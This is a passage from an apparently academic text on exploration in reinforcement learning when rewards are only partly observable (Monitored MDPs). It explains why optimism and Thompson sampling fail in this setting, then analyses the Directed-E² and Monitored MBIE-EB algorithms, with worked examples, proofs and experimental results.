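Visible rewards elsewhere in the corridor don't help. Parisi and colleagues consider a version in which each empty cell gives a visible penalty proportional to its distance from the large coin. In an ordinary MDP, such penalties would guide the agent towards that coin. Suppose the reward for entering an empty cell is −0.01 times its distance from the large coin. Walking to the large coin then incurs penalties of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, which lower its apparent value from 0.970 to 0.911. The near coin still appears to be worth 1 because the agent can take it without penalty, so the penalties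 make the wrong choice look better by comparison.

Another form of optimism adds a bonus to each estimate, typically $\beta/\sqrt{N}$, where $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus and $N$ counts either visits or seen rewards. If $N$ counts visits, the bonus falls to a tenth of its original size after 100 visits to the near coin, although the agent has learned nothing about the coin. If $N$ counts seen rewards, the bonus never shrinks and the agent keeps returning to the near coin.

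Kazemipour and colleagues count seen rewards. They note that this optimism never fades if a reward can never appear, but they write that the guarantee for MBIE-EB, a standard algorithm with bonuses of this form, applies directly to solvable Mon-MDPs. The corridor makes this doubtful. It is solvable because the agent can see both coins' rewards by pushing the button, but the bonus for the near coin doesn't shrink when the agent collects the coin without seeing its reward. MBIE-EB's guarantee relies on the agent learning more about a poorly known state-action pair each time it visits that pair. The version used by Kazemipour and colleagues also has a bonus for unfamiliar transitions, which may well lead the agent to the button early. An agent that already knew the transitions and the monitor rewards would have no such reason to push it.

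### Posterior sampling

In posterior sampling, known in bandit problems as Thompson sampling, the agent keeps a probability for each model of the world that fits its evidence. It draws one model at random according to those probabilities, acts as if that model were true, and updates the probabilities with what it sees. This method doesn't rely on optimistic guesses, and in many ordinary problems it explores more efficiently than optimistic methods do.

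In the corridor it fails for nearly the same reason. Suppose the agent knows that one coin is worth 1 and the other 0.1, and considers both arrangements equally likely. The best plan is to take the near coin if the agent draws the model in which that coin is the large one, and the far coin if it draws the other model. Pushing the button isn't the best plan in either model, so the agent never pushes it. It therefore never sees either coin's reward, its probabilities stay at one half, and it chooses between the coins at random forever. If the far coin is the large one, the agent loses 0.435 per episode on average.

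Posterior sampling never takes an action that is suboptimal under every model the agent considers possible, and accepting a penalty to observe a reward is often such an action. Krueger and colleagues made this point about active reinforcement learning, where the agent incurs a penalty every time it observes a reward. Schulze and Evans argued more generally that optimism and posterior sampling both choose actions as if the agent knew its MDP, and that an agent certain of its model, even one it has just drawn at random, has no use for information.

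Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) make the same argument for partial monitoring in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*. They use the spam filter described at the start, which learns what a message was only by answering "don't know" at a loss of $c$. Suppose that either every message is spam or none is, with equal probability. Answering "don't know" once would reveal which. Thompson sampling never does this, because it draws one of the two possibilities and gives the matching answer. It therefore gets half of the messages wrong on average, or 500 out of 1,000, when a single loss of $c$ would have prevented all of these mistakes. The failure occurs for any positive $c$, including values below 1/2, for which the game is easy.

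When $c$ is small, asking is better even in the short run. *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (2019) uses the same game with $c = 1/4$. An agent that considers both answers equally likely loses 1/2 on average by guessing and 1/4 by asking. Thompson sampling still guesses, because it compares the actions under one sampled model at a time instead of averaging over its beliefs.

The simplest fix is to force some exploration. Lattimore and Szepesvári mix Thompson sampling with a small probability of choosing an action uniformly at random. If that probability shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$ over $n$ rounds, the regret grows no faster than $n^{2/3}$, the best possible rate for hard games. Ignoring constants, that is about one random choice in a hundred over a million rounds.

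Random actions would also free the corridor agent from the trap. If it acts at random a tenth of the time and has three actions (left, right and push), it pushes the button at the start of about one episode in 30. With the monitor on, taking the near coin appears to be worth $1 - 1 = 0$, slightly more than switching the monitor off first ($-1 + 0.99 = -0.01$). The agent therefore takes the near coin and learns that it is worth only 0.1. This happens quickly because the button is right beside the agent. If switching the monitor on took five consecutive actions that the agent would only choose at random, it would succeed in about one episode in 24 million. Forced exploration therefore works better for bandits than for problems with states.

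Parisi and colleagues cite *The End of Optimism?* by Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) in their case against optimism. The paper mentions partial monitoring as a well-known failure of optimism, but its own result concerns bandits with visible, noisy rewards. In its example, the payoffs of three arms depend on two unknown numbers. Arm 1 pays the first number, which is 1, and arm 2 pays the second, which is 0. Arm 3 pays slightly less than the first number, plus a small multiple of the second, so it is almost as good as arm 1. Pulling arm 2 quickly shows that arm 3 is worse than arm 1. But an optimistic algorithm soon finds that arm 2 pays badly and mostly stops pulling it, so it has to tell arms 1 and 3 apart from their nearly equal payoffs. Its regret can exceed the best achievable regret by any factor if the gap between arms 1 and 3 is small enough. The algorithm still sees every payoff and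 can eventually find the best arm, whereas in the corridor more time doesn't help.

### Estimating what a look is worth

An agent can also estimate the value of information and seek it only when that value exceeds the reward it must give up. In principle, it can compute this value exactly by planning over every belief it might come to hold. Krueger and colleagues point out that for $K$ arms with rewards of 0 or 1, this calculation involves on the order of $n^{2K}$ states over $n$ rounds. With two arms and 1,000 rounds, that is about $10^{12}$ states.

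One shortcut is to ask whether the next observation would improve the next decision. This tends to make the agent stop looking too early, because a single observation rarely changes which action appears best. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, give an example with one action that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and an unfamiliar one that does so with probability either 0.75 or 0.25. Suppose the agent gives the better case a probability of 0.2. After one success, its estimate for the unfamiliar action rises to 0.46, which is still below 0.5. The observation therefore has zero value under the shortcut, and the agent never tries the action, even though two successes in a row would have raised the estimate to 0.60.

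Krueger and colleagues' own rule, the mind-changing cost heuristic, avoids this by estimating how many looks in a row it would take to change which option the agent prefers. The agent pays to look if the total fee for those looks is less than a set multiple of the regret it expects from committing to its current favourite. In their bandit tests, the rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more robust to changes in the fee.

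Russo and Van Roy propose information-directed sampling, which weighs regret against information directly. At each round, the agent chooses its action probabilities $\pi$ to minimise

$$\Psi(\pi) = \frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)},$$

where $\Delta(\pi)$ is the expected regret of the round and $g(\pi)$ is the expected information about which action is best. In the corridor, treat each plan as one action and suppose again that the agent doesn't know which coin is the large one. Taking the near coin unseen has an expected regret of 0.435 and yields no information, so its ratio is infinite. Pushing the button and then taking the near coin has an expected regret of 1.43 and yields one bit, because it settles the question, so its ratio is about 2.05. Mixing the two is better still. The ratio is lowest, at about 1.73, when the agent pushes the button with a probability of 44%. The agent would therefore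 push it within two or three episodes on average, and then take the right coin every time.

Unlike optimism and posterior sampling, this method can choose an action that is certainly not the best one. Russo and Van Roy prove a general bound on its regret, but they acknowledge that even the one-round problem can be computationally demanding when there are many actions or when the information is hard to calculate. Treating whole plans as actions, as in the corridor, quickly becomes impractical, since the nine-cell grid with the Ask monitor has more than 16 million deterministic policies. The method also needs a prior over reward tables, so it has the same computational problem as the POMDP approach.

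Schulze and Evans's algorithm, BAMCP++, approximates the exact calculation by simulating possible futures. Its choices approach the best ones for the agent's prior as the number of simulations grows. With 200,000 simulations per step, it was close to optimal on a two-armed bandit with more than 15 rounds and a fee of 0.5. With exactly 15 rounds, it still wrongly rated looking as worse than not looking after 100,000 simulations. Looking helps only if the agent uses the information well afterwards, and in most simulated futures it doesn't. On a ten-state problem with 50 episodes and a maximum score of 50, BAMCP++ scored 32.9, while a Q-learner that paid to see each reward on its first few visits scored 42.9.

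### Intrinsic rewards

Intrinsic rewards, the artificial bonuses that agents often use when rewards are sparse, take much less computation. They depend only on things the agent can always observe, require no beliefs about reward functions, and work with neural networks.

Adding these bonuses to the task's rewards is difficult because they must last until the agent has seen the rewards it needs, then fade soon enough for it to do its task. Parisi and colleagues' tests include a bonus of $0.01/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ counts visits to a joint state and action. In the corridor, such a bonus could never make up for a monitor reward of −1. A bonus of $2/\sqrt{N}$ could, but after 100 visits it would still be 0.2, twice the value of the near coin, and the agent might keep collecting bonuses long after it had learned where the coins are.

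Parisi and colleagues list further drawbacks of intrinsic rewards. These bonuses change during training, so the values the agent is learning change too. They are sensitive to noise and often reflect only the next step, which is a problem when the agent needs a long sequence of actions to see a reward. They also often have no convergence guarantee, and how well they work depends heavily on the task and the bonus. The deeper problem in a Mon-MDP is that the agent uses the same values to decide where to explore and how to earn rewards, so a fee or a wrong reward estimate can still steer it away from the actions that would let it see more.

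### Where optimism still works

Optimism remains the best of these methods when rewards and transitions are deterministic and the agent sees every reward, because one visit is enough to correct a guess and the agent wastes no steps on random actions. Parisi and colleagues use a purely greedy agent with high starting values as their best-case baseline for such problems. In their tests, it behaved optimally when every reward was visible but did much worse when some were hidden.

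Randomness in the environment causes a separate problem. Even when every reward was visible, the same baseline failed on River Swim, a chain of six states in which a current often pushes the agent back. A few unlucky attempts to swim upstream can probably lower a starting guess below the true value, and the agent then stops trying. Bonuses that shrink gradually with the number of visits handle this better, and MBIE-EB has a guarantee for ordinary MDPs with random transitions.

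Optimistic exploration can still work when some rewards are hidden. Suppose a monitor shows each reward with 5% probability, whatever the agent does. An agent that keeps its high guess until it sees the reward will still correct every guess that matters, though it needs about 20 times as many visits. Optimism fails when the actions that appear best also hide their rewards.

Optimism also remains sound for anything the agent can always observe, including transitions, monitor rewards and whether a reward appeared. An agent can therefore be optimistic about its chance of seeing a reward and go where it might see one. Monitored MBIE-EB searches for hidden rewards this way.

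## Exploring by visiting the least-tried actions (Directed-E²)

An agent that ignored rewards while exploring would avoid the trap in the corridor with two coins, because neither the unseen coins nor the penalty for pushing the button would influence where it went. In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm called Directed Exploration-Exploitation, or Directed-E². The agent learns one set of values for earning rewards and another for getting from place to place. At each step it follows one or the other, rather than adding them together as it would with an exploration bonus.

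### The rule for each step

Let $N(s,a)$ be the number of times the agent has taken joint action $a$ in joint state $s$, whether or not it saw the reward. At step $t$, the agent does the following:

1. It finds the pair with the smallest count and makes it the goal, $(s^G,a^G)$. If several pairs tie, it takes the first one in a fixed order.
2. It computes the ratio $\beta_t = \log t \,/\, N(s^G,a^G)$.
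3. If $\beta_t$ is above a threshold $\bar\beta$, it explores by taking an action from the goal policy, $\pi_{\text{goal}}(a \mid s_t, s^G, a^G)$, which steers towards the goal.
4. Otherwise it exploits, taking the action with the highest value in its Q table.

The rule sets a quota of visits to each pair that rises slowly with time. With a threshold of 1, the agent explores at step 10,000 if any pair has fewer than 10 visits, since $\log 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$. At step 1,000,000 the quota is 14. A pair with no visits makes the ratio infinite, so the agent can't exploit until it has visited every pair at least once. Lowering the threshold raises the quota: at 0.01, the agent would need 1,382 visits to every pair by step 1,000,000.

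Breaking ties in a fixed order keeps the agent from switching goals on the way. If the household robot had never vacuumed the bedroom or the study and broke ties at random at every step, it might walk towards the bedroom, then the study, then the bedroom again. With a fixed order, it keeps the same goal until it gets there. Counts never go down, so during the trip no other pair can fall below the goal's count, and no pair earlier in the order can newly tie with it. The ratio also stays above the threshold, because $\log t$ grows while the goal's count stays the same. The order ignores distance, though, so the robot may walk past an untried action next to it on its way to one at the other end of the house.

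### Successor functions

The goal policy needs to know how to reach any pair from anywhere. Parisi and colleagues adapt an idea that Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, the successor representation, which predicts how often an agent will be in a given state in the future, with later visits counting for less. Their version, the successor function or S-function, does this for a state-action pair $(s_i,a_j)$:

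$$S^{\pi}_{s_i a_j}(s,a) = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{n}\,\Pr\big(s_{t+n} = s_i,\ a_{t+n} = a_j \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\big)$$

Each probability is the chance of making the visit exactly $n$ steps from now. This is an ordinary Q-function for an artificial task in which the only reward is 1 for making that particular visit, so Q-learning can estimate its best value:

$$S_{s_i a_j}(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,S_{s_i a_j}(s_t,a_t) + \alpha_t\Big(\mathbb{1}\{s_t = s_i,\ a_t = a_j\} + \gamma \max_a S_{s_i a_j}(s_{t+1},a)\Big)$$

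The artificial reward $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the agent makes the visit and 0 otherwise. The agent keeps one such table for every joint pair. To reach a goal, it takes the action with the highest value in that goal's table. If the visit is three steps away along one route and eight along another, the first visit adds $0.99^3 = 0.970$ to the value of the short route and $0.99^8 = 0.923$ to the value of the long one, so the agent takes the short route.

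The artificial reward is 1 for the visit and 0 for everything else, so the agent always knows it and can update the S-functions at every step, even when the environment reward is ⊥. A wrong reward estimate can spoil the Q table, but it doesn't affect the S-functions or where the agent explores. In the corridor, pushing the button is another state-action pair with a low count, so the agent pushes it however low its Q value is. Optimistic initial values are also safe for the S-functions, and Parisi and colleagues start all the entries at 1.

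Preferring high S values is the same as preferring fast routes only if actions have predictable results. Suppose one route always takes 100 steps, and another takes one step half of the time and 1,000 steps the other half. The second route is about five times slower on average, but with a discount factor of 0.99 its value is $0.5 \times 0.99 \approx 0.50$ against $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so the agent prefers it. Parisi and colleagues note this tendency to ignore rare long delays. It slows exploration but doesn't invalidate their proof, which only requires that trips have a finite average length.

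### Why the agent keeps exploring and still settles down

The proof concerns the two GLIE conditions of Singh and colleagues, which require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often and to act greedily in the limit. Parisi and colleagues define the goal-relative diameter of a goal policy as the average number of steps it takes to reach a goal from the worst starting state. They assume that this diameter is at most some fixed number $\bar D$ for every goal.

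The first step is to bound how often the agent sets off for a given pair $(s,a)$. Let $I_t$ be the number of such departures before step $t$. The agent can't set off again until it has arrived, so $I_t$ is at most the number of visits plus one. At its last departure, at step $t' \le t$, the ratio was above the threshold, which means that the pair had fewer than $\log t' / \bar\beta$ visits. Hence

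$$I_t(s,a) < \frac{\log t}{\bar\beta} + 1.$$

Each trip takes at most $\bar D$ steps on average. Multiplying by $\bar D$, adding up all $K$ joint pairs and dividing by $t$ gives a bound on $X_t$, the share of its time that the agent has spent exploring:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_t] < \frac{K \bar D\,(1 + \log t/\bar\beta)}{t}$$

With 100 pairs, a diameter of 20, a threshold of 1 and a million steps, the bound is $(100 \times 20 / 1{,}000{,}000) \times (13.8 + 1) \approx 0.0296$, so the agent explores less than 3% of the time on average. The bound tends to zero because $t$ grows much faster than its logarithm.

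An average could still hide a few very bad runs. Markov's inequality limits these: for a quantity that is never negative, the probability of reaching a level $c$ is at most the average divided by $c$. In the example, the chance that the agent has spent 10% or more of its time exploring is at most $0.0296/0.1$, or about 30%. Parisi and colleagues set $c = 1/\sqrt t$, a level that itself shrinks to zero, and get

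$$\Pr\Big[X_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\sqrt t}\Big] < \frac{K \bar D\,(1 + \log t/\bar\beta)}{\sqrt t} \to 0.$$

So the probability that the agent spends more than any fixed share of its time exploring tends to zero. In the example, this last bound is above 1, and so uninformative, until about two billion steps.

The agent also tries every pair infinitely often. It exploits only when every pair has at least $\log t/\bar\beta$ visits, and this threshold grows without limit. Since the agent exploits at arbitrarily late steps, every pair's visit count must grow without limit.

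The proof shows that exploration takes up a vanishing share of the agent's time, which is enough for its average performance to approach the best possible one. This falls slightly short of GLIE as Singh and colleagues define it, which requires the policy itself to become greedy. Suppose the best policy never uses a certain pair and the threshold is 1. After 14 visits to that pair, the agent leaves it alone until $\log t$ passes 14, at about step 1.2 million, and then certainly goes back. The next return comes at about step 3.3 million, and the agent keeps returning forever.

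For the Q values to converge as well, the conditions given earlier for the reward-model method must hold. One of them is that the agent can get from any joint state to any other. This condition also makes it possible to bound the diameter, but the goal policy must actually take the agent from one state to the other. A policy that chooses actions at random does this, and so does any mixture with a fixed chance of a random action, even if the S-functions are completely wrong.

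The resulting $\bar D$ can be huge, though. Suppose the agent chooses among five actions, acts at random 10% of the time, and has a faulty table that points the wrong way in five successive cells. If each wrong move undoes its progress, it must pick the right action at random five times in a row, which has a probability of about one in 312 million. Faulty tables normally improve long before that, but the proof doesn't cover how fast. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it gives no number of steps after which the greedy policy is good.

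### Tests on 48 problems

Parisi and colleagues tested the method on eight small environments. In seven of them, the agent moves around a grid or stays put. Staying on a large coin earns 1 and staying on a small coin earns 0.1. Either ends the episode, so an agent that stops on a small coin loses the chance to earn the larger reward.

| Environment | Size | Training steps | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
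| Empty | 6×6 | 5,000 | The large coin is in the far corner and a small one is closer |
| Loop | 3×3 | 5,000 | Visiting one corner forces the agent round a one-way loop |
| Hazard | 4×4 | 10,000 | Clouds worth −10, and quicksand in which 90% of moves fail |
| One-Way | 3×4 | 10,000 | The only route to the large coin crosses clouds worth −0.1 |
| Corridor | 20 cells | 30,000 | The coin is at the far end |
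| Two-Room | 2×11 | 5,000 | One-way cells separate the small coin from the large one |
| Two-Room | 3×5 | 10,000 | Quicksand can trap the agent between the rooms |
| River Swim | 6 cells | 20,000 | A current pushes the agent away from the large reward |

They combined each environment with the Full, Random, Ask, Button, Experts and Level Up monitors, which makes 48 problems. They trained longer with the harder monitors, multiplying the number of steps in the table by two for Button, three for Ask, ten for Experts and 20 for Level Up.

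The five baselines use the same Q-learning update and the same kind of reward model, and differ in how they explore:

- Optimism always takes the action with the highest Q value and starts those values high.
- Naive is epsilon-greedy.
- Intrinsic is also epsilon-greedy but adds a small reward for rarely tried pairs.
- UCB adds a bonus to each Q value that shrinks as the agent repeats the action.
- Q-Counts uses a similar bonus, based on how often the agent has tried the actions that lie further along the route as well as the immediate one.

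Parisi and colleagues ran each method 100 times on each problem with different random seeds. At 1,000 points during training, they measured the total reward of the greedy policy.

Directed-E² was the only method that found the optimal policy in the great majority of runs for every environment and monitor. The baselines learned fairly quickly when every reward was visible and still did reasonably well with the Random monitor, which the agent can't influence. They did much worse when seeing rewards required a penalized action.

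Pure optimism still performed best when every reward was visible and every action had a predictable result, because Directed-E² wastes time revisiting state-action pairs. River Swim was the only environment where Directed-E² wasn't significantly better than the baselines, though it was never worse than any of them.

The number of rewards that each method observed during training largely explains the results. With the Ask monitor, half of the joint pairs include a request, and Directed-E² saw a reward on about half of its steps, roughly 7,500 of 15,000 in the Empty grid. With four experts, a quarter of the pairs include the right one, and it saw about 12,500 rewards in 50,000 steps. Uniform exploration should produce about these rates. The baselines saw far fewer rewards. In one run of River Swim with the Button monitor, Directed-E² visited each of the 24 joint pairs between 374 and 3,425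 times, while the baselines rarely visited most of the pairs with monitoring on and never tried some of them.

Directed-E² started with Q values of −10 and the baselines with 1 (50 in River Swim), which makes the comparison less clean. Parisi and colleagues also tried the low starting values on every baseline except Optimism, and report that those baselines did significantly worse, often settling for a small coin. The difference in starting values therefore doesn't seem to account for the result.

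The second detail matters more. The experiments set the threshold at 0.01, and Directed-E² never got down to it during training, so it never exploited. The Empty grid with Ask has $36 \times 5 \times 2 = 360$ joint pairs, and even with perfectly even visits the agent would need about 470,000 steps to reach the threshold. Training lasted 15,000. The experiments therefore show that even coverage of the joint pairs, together with a reward model, produces a good greedy policy, but they don't test the switch between exploring and exploiting, which is the subject of the proof. The test scores also leave out the monitor rewards lost during training, which come to 1,500 for an agent that asks 7,500 times.

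### What even coverage costs

The agent needs one S-function per joint pair, and each S-function has one entry per joint pair, so memory grows with the square of the number of joint pairs. The Empty grid has 36 cells and five moves, or 180 environment pairs. The table shows how the monitors multiply that number, assuming four experts and three levels.

| Monitor | Joint pairs | S-function entries | Training steps per joint pair |
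|---|---|---|---|
| Full or Random | 180 | 32,400 | 28 |
| Ask | 360 | 129,600 | 42 |
| Button | 360 | 129,600 | 28 |
| Experts | 2,880 | 8,294,400 | 17 |
| Level Up | 2,160 | 4,665,600 | 46 |

A computer can easily store the eight million numbers needed for this 36-cell grid, but a problem with 100,000 joint pairs would need ten billion. Updating every S-function at every step also takes one update per joint pair each time. Parisi and colleagues suggest replacing the tables with one neural network that takes the current state and the goal state as inputs.

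Directed-E² spends many of its visits on joint pairs that reveal no reward. With four experts, three quarters of all visits end in ⊥, and with 100 experts 99% would. Kazemipour and colleagues criticise the algorithm for trying every joint pair regardless of its importance for the return. They show that it did worse with N-Experts than with Ask, though the environment was the same and had no more rewards to learn.

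The algorithm also counts visits, although a visit often doesn't reveal the reward the agent needs to see. Suppose only one joint pair can show a certain reward, and does so on 5% of visits. With a threshold of 1, the agent has visited that pair about 14 times by step 1,000,000, and there is a 49% chance it still hasn't seen the reward. The second count described at the start, which goes up only when a reward appears, would reveal the problem, but Directed-E² doesn't use it to choose goals. Parisi and colleagues propose as future work that an agent with a model of the monitor could plan which rewards to observe, such as the least observed, instead of which pairs to visit.

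Early in training, the S-functions are too inaccurate to guide the agent, so it relies on random actions. In the tests, the chance of a random action within the goal policy fell steadily from 1 to 0. Ending at 0 breaks the proof's requirement of some permanent randomness, although this probably matters little once the S-functions are good. Random movement is slow. In a corridor of 20 cells, an agent that chooses uniformly among five actions, only two of which move it, takes 950 steps on average to get from one end to the other, while an agent that knows the way takes 19. In one run of River Swim with the Button monitor, the ratio $\beta_t$ rose and fell irregularly for about the first 8,000 of 40,000 steps, until the S-functions were accurate enough for the agent to reach its goals quickly. Parisi and colleagues mention "balanced wandering", in which the agent takes the action it has tried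 least in its current state, as a possible improvement.

A more serious weakness is that the agent can get stuck pursuing a goal it can't reach. Suppose a robot starts in the kitchen with a camera whose battery is full and drains at every step. The joint state "bedroom, battery full" never occurs. If the robot's list of pairs includes this state, its count stays at 0, the ratio is infinite, and the robot heads for it forever. A designer can avoid this by listing only states that the robot has visited.

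That doesn't help when a goal is reachable only from some starting points. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on exploration without rewards that Parisi co-wrote, gives an example with two sealed rooms. Every episode starts in one of them, but less often in the second, so the second room's tiles have the lowest counts. An agent in the first room that always heads for the least-visited tile would walk to the wall and stop there.

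Their remedy is to multiply the novelty of a goal by how easily the agent can reach it:

$$\text{score}(g \mid s) = \frac{V(s,g)}{n_g}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of visits to goal $g$, and $V(s,g)$ is a successor value, which is 0 for an unreachable goal and close to 1 for a nearby goal. Suppose goal A is 200 steps away with two visits, and goal B is 10 steps away with five. With $\gamma = 0.99$, A scores $0.134/2 = 0.067$ and B scores $0.904/5 = 0.181$. The agent goes to B, whereas Directed-E² would walk 200 steps to A. B's score drops below A's once B has 14 visits, so the agent eventually goes to A.

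In two grids with unreachable areas, the agent chose impossible goals about an eighth as often with the reachability factor as with novelty alone. The method uses neural networks and approximate counts, so it also works in continuous problems such as balancing a pole. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that counting doesn't help with camera images, where nearly every observation is unique. They didn't test problems with hidden rewards, so it's unknown whether the rule would find the few joint states in which a monitor is on.

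### When some rewards never appear

The proof that the agent keeps exploring doesn't involve rewards, so it still holds when some of them can never be seen. But the agent's final policy can depend on the reward model's starting values, because the model's estimate of a reward that never appears doesn't change, and the Q values converge to whatever is optimal given that estimate.

The small random starting values that Parisi and colleagues chose are harmless if every reward is eventually observed. Kazemipour and colleagues tested them on their Bottleneck grid, where the cells with hidden rewards earn −10. Directed-E² valued those cells at about 0, so it kept walking over them and learned essentially nothing useful.

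They also report that starting the reward model at the lowest possible reward restores convergence, now to the minimax-optimal policy. Entries that are never updated then exactly match their values in the worst-case problem $M_\downarrow$. Each other entry is an average of observed rewards, so the first observation replaces its starting value.

Pessimistic starting values do less harm in Directed-E² than in most algorithms, which are likely never to try an action they rate as badly as possible. Directed-E² doesn't use its Q values when it explores, so it tries the action anyway and corrects the estimate if it observes the reward. Pessimistic starting values therefore seem a better default than random ones, even for someone who believes the problem is solvable. The designer does need to know the lowest possible reward, and the agent will keep visiting the harmful cells to meet its visit quota,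 with a reward of −10 each time.

### Reward-free exploration

Related research takes the separation of exploring from earning reward further. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020), the agent first explores without any rewards. It then receives a reward function and must compute a good policy from the data it has already collected. The same data must work for any number of reward functions, which is useful when a designer expects to revise the rewards by trial and error.

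The algorithm works in episodes of $H$ steps. For every state and every step of the episode, it sets an artificial reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and runs an existing learning algorithm to find policies that get there. It then picks among all these policies at random to collect data, estimates the transitions, and plans for whatever reward function it is given. The artificial rewards serve the same purpose as in Directed-E², and Parisi and colleagues acknowledge the connection.

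Jin and colleagues ignore hard-to-reach states. If no policy reaches a state with a probability above one in a million, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, that state can add at most $H \times 10^{-6}$ to the value of any policy. Directed-E² would still require as many visits to that state as to any other.

They also show that the policy is within a chosen distance $\eta$ of optimal after $H^5|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|/\eta^2$ episodes, leaving out constants, logarithms and a smaller term. They prove that no algorithm can do better than $H^2|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|/\eta^2$ in the worst case. An agent that knows its reward function in advance needs about $|\mathcal S|$ times fewer episodes than this lower bound, so the extra factor comes from having to prepare for any reward.

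Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, settled the power of $H$ for problems whose transitions may differ from one step of the episode to the next. They proved that $H^3|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|/\eta^2$ episodes are necessary, which matches what an algorithm by Ménard and colleagues had achieved in 2021, up to logarithms. They also studied the reward-agnostic case, in which the reward function comes from a limited list. There the leading term loses one factor of $|\mathcal S|$, and their algorithm needs about

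$$\frac{H^3|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\eta^2} + \frac{H^4|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|}{\eta}$$

episodes. The second term is the larger one unless $\eta$ is below $1/(H|\mathcal S|)$. With 36 states and 50 steps, that means an accuracy finer than about 0.0006. For the best earlier algorithm, by Li and colleagues, the corresponding figure would be about $10^{-12}$, so the improvement is real even though the saving still appears only at high accuracy.

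These guarantees don't transfer directly to a Mon-MDP, because the agent isn't given the reward function after exploring and has to observe the rewards itself, in the right monitor states. Jin and colleagues point out that visiting every significant pair often enough to learn the transitions is also enough to learn the rewards, if the agent can see them. The same argument should work for the joint process of a Mon-MDP, with about $1/\rho$ times as many visits if rewards appear only with probability $\rho$.

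But the bound would then count joint states and joint actions. Adding four experts multiplies $|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|$ by 64, although the Empty grid still has only 180 environment rewards to learn. Both approaches treat the monitor as more states and actions to explore, when the agent mainly needs to learn from it where rewards are likely to appear.

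## Exploring with a learned model and a limited search for hidden rewards (Monitored MBIE-EB)

Directed-E² visits every joint state-action pair about equally often, including pairs that can't show a reward. Kazemipour and colleagues designed Monitored MBIE-EB to avoid many of those visits by keeping track of where the agent has looked for a reward without success. The agent builds a model of the environment and the monitor, spends some episodes looking for rewards it has never seen, and spends the rest acting on what it knows. If a reward still hasn't appeared, the agent assumes it has the lowest possible value, so it aims for the minimax-optimal policy.

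### The starting point: a model and a bonus

Strehl and Littman analysed MBIE-EB, or "model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus", for ordinary MDPs in 2008. "Model-based" means that the agent estimates the transition and reward functions, whereas Q-learning estimates only values. The agent calculates its estimates from counts of what it has observed. In River Swim, for example, swimming right from a middle cell takes the agent forward with probability 0.35, leaves it in place with probability 0.6 and carries it back with probability 0.05. If the agent has tried this 20 times and moved forward eight times, stayed 11 times and drifted back once, its estimates are 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05.

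The agent then solves for the values that fit its model:

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \bar R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} \tilde Q(s',a') + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average reward seen, $\bar P$ contains the estimated transition probabilities, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits to $(s,a)$. The usual way to solve the equation is value iteration, which starts from any guess and repeatedly applies the equation to every state and action until the values stop changing.

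The last term is the bonus. It shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, as the typical error of an average does. Because the bonus is part of the value, it carries back to earlier states as a reward would. A bonus of 0.5 that is 20 steps away adds $0.99^{20} \times 0.5 = 0.41$ to the value of setting off towards it, so the agent can plan a long trip to somewhere unfamiliar.

Strehl and Littman proved that, with high probability, MBIE-EB's policy is more than $\varepsilon$ below optimal on at most about $|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A| / (\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6)$ steps, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Directed-E² has no comparable bound.

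A model also makes better use of each observation. When the household robot first sees a reward for watering a plant, Q-learning needs repeated trips to carry that value back to the states near the watering can, while value iteration can update every state before the next episode. The model also takes less memory. With four experts, the 36-cell Empty grid has 2,880 joint pairs and 144 joint states, so a full transition table has 414,720 entries, compared with 8.3 million for the S-functions of Directed-E².

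### A separate bonus for each unknown

Kazemipour and colleagues adapt MBIE-EB to Mon-MDPs in three steps. The first is to give each unknown quantity its own bonus. The agent has to learn the environment reward, the monitor reward and the joint transitions, and it collects evidence about them at different rates. The estimated reward for a joint pair, including bonuses, becomes

$$\bar R^e(s^e,a^e) + \bar R^m(s^m,a^m) + \frac{\beta^e}{\sqrt{N(s^e,a^e)}} + \frac{\beta^m}{\sqrt{N(s^m,a^m)}} + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}.$$

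The count $N(s^e,a^e)$ includes only the visits to $(s^e,a^e)$ on which the agent saw the environment reward. The other two counts go up on every visit, because the agent always sees monitor rewards and transitions.

Suppose the agent spreads 28,800 steps evenly over the Empty grid with four experts. It has then visited each joint pair 10 times and tried each of the 16 monitor pairs 1,800 times. It saw the environment reward on a quarter of its steps, so it has seen each of the 180 environment rewards 40 times. If all three scales were 1, the bonuses would be 0.32 for the transitions, 0.02 for the monitor reward and 0.16 for the environment reward. Using the joint count for everything would raise the monitor reward's bonus from 0.02 to 0.32, making the agent far too unsure of the monitor rewards.

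### The lowest reward for anything never seen

When $N(s^e,a^e)$ is zero, the agent has no average reward to use, and the first bonus is undefined. Ordinary MBIE-EB would give the pair a high starting value, and that value never falls if the monitor never shows the reward.

The second step removes this optimism by replacing $\bar R^e(s^e,a^e)$ in the formula above with the lowest possible environment reward, $r^e_{\min}$, and dropping the environment reward's bonus. The agent remains optimistic about the monitor reward and the transitions, which it can always observe.

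This creates the opposite problem, in which a single missed reward can make the agent pessimistic, possibly forever. Kazemipour's thesis gives the example of a robot that correctly waters a large flower pot but gets no reward because its owner is busy. If a monitor shows a reward on 5% of tries, the first try reveals none 95% of the time, and the agent then values the action as if it were the worst possible mistake.

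### Episodes that only look for rewards

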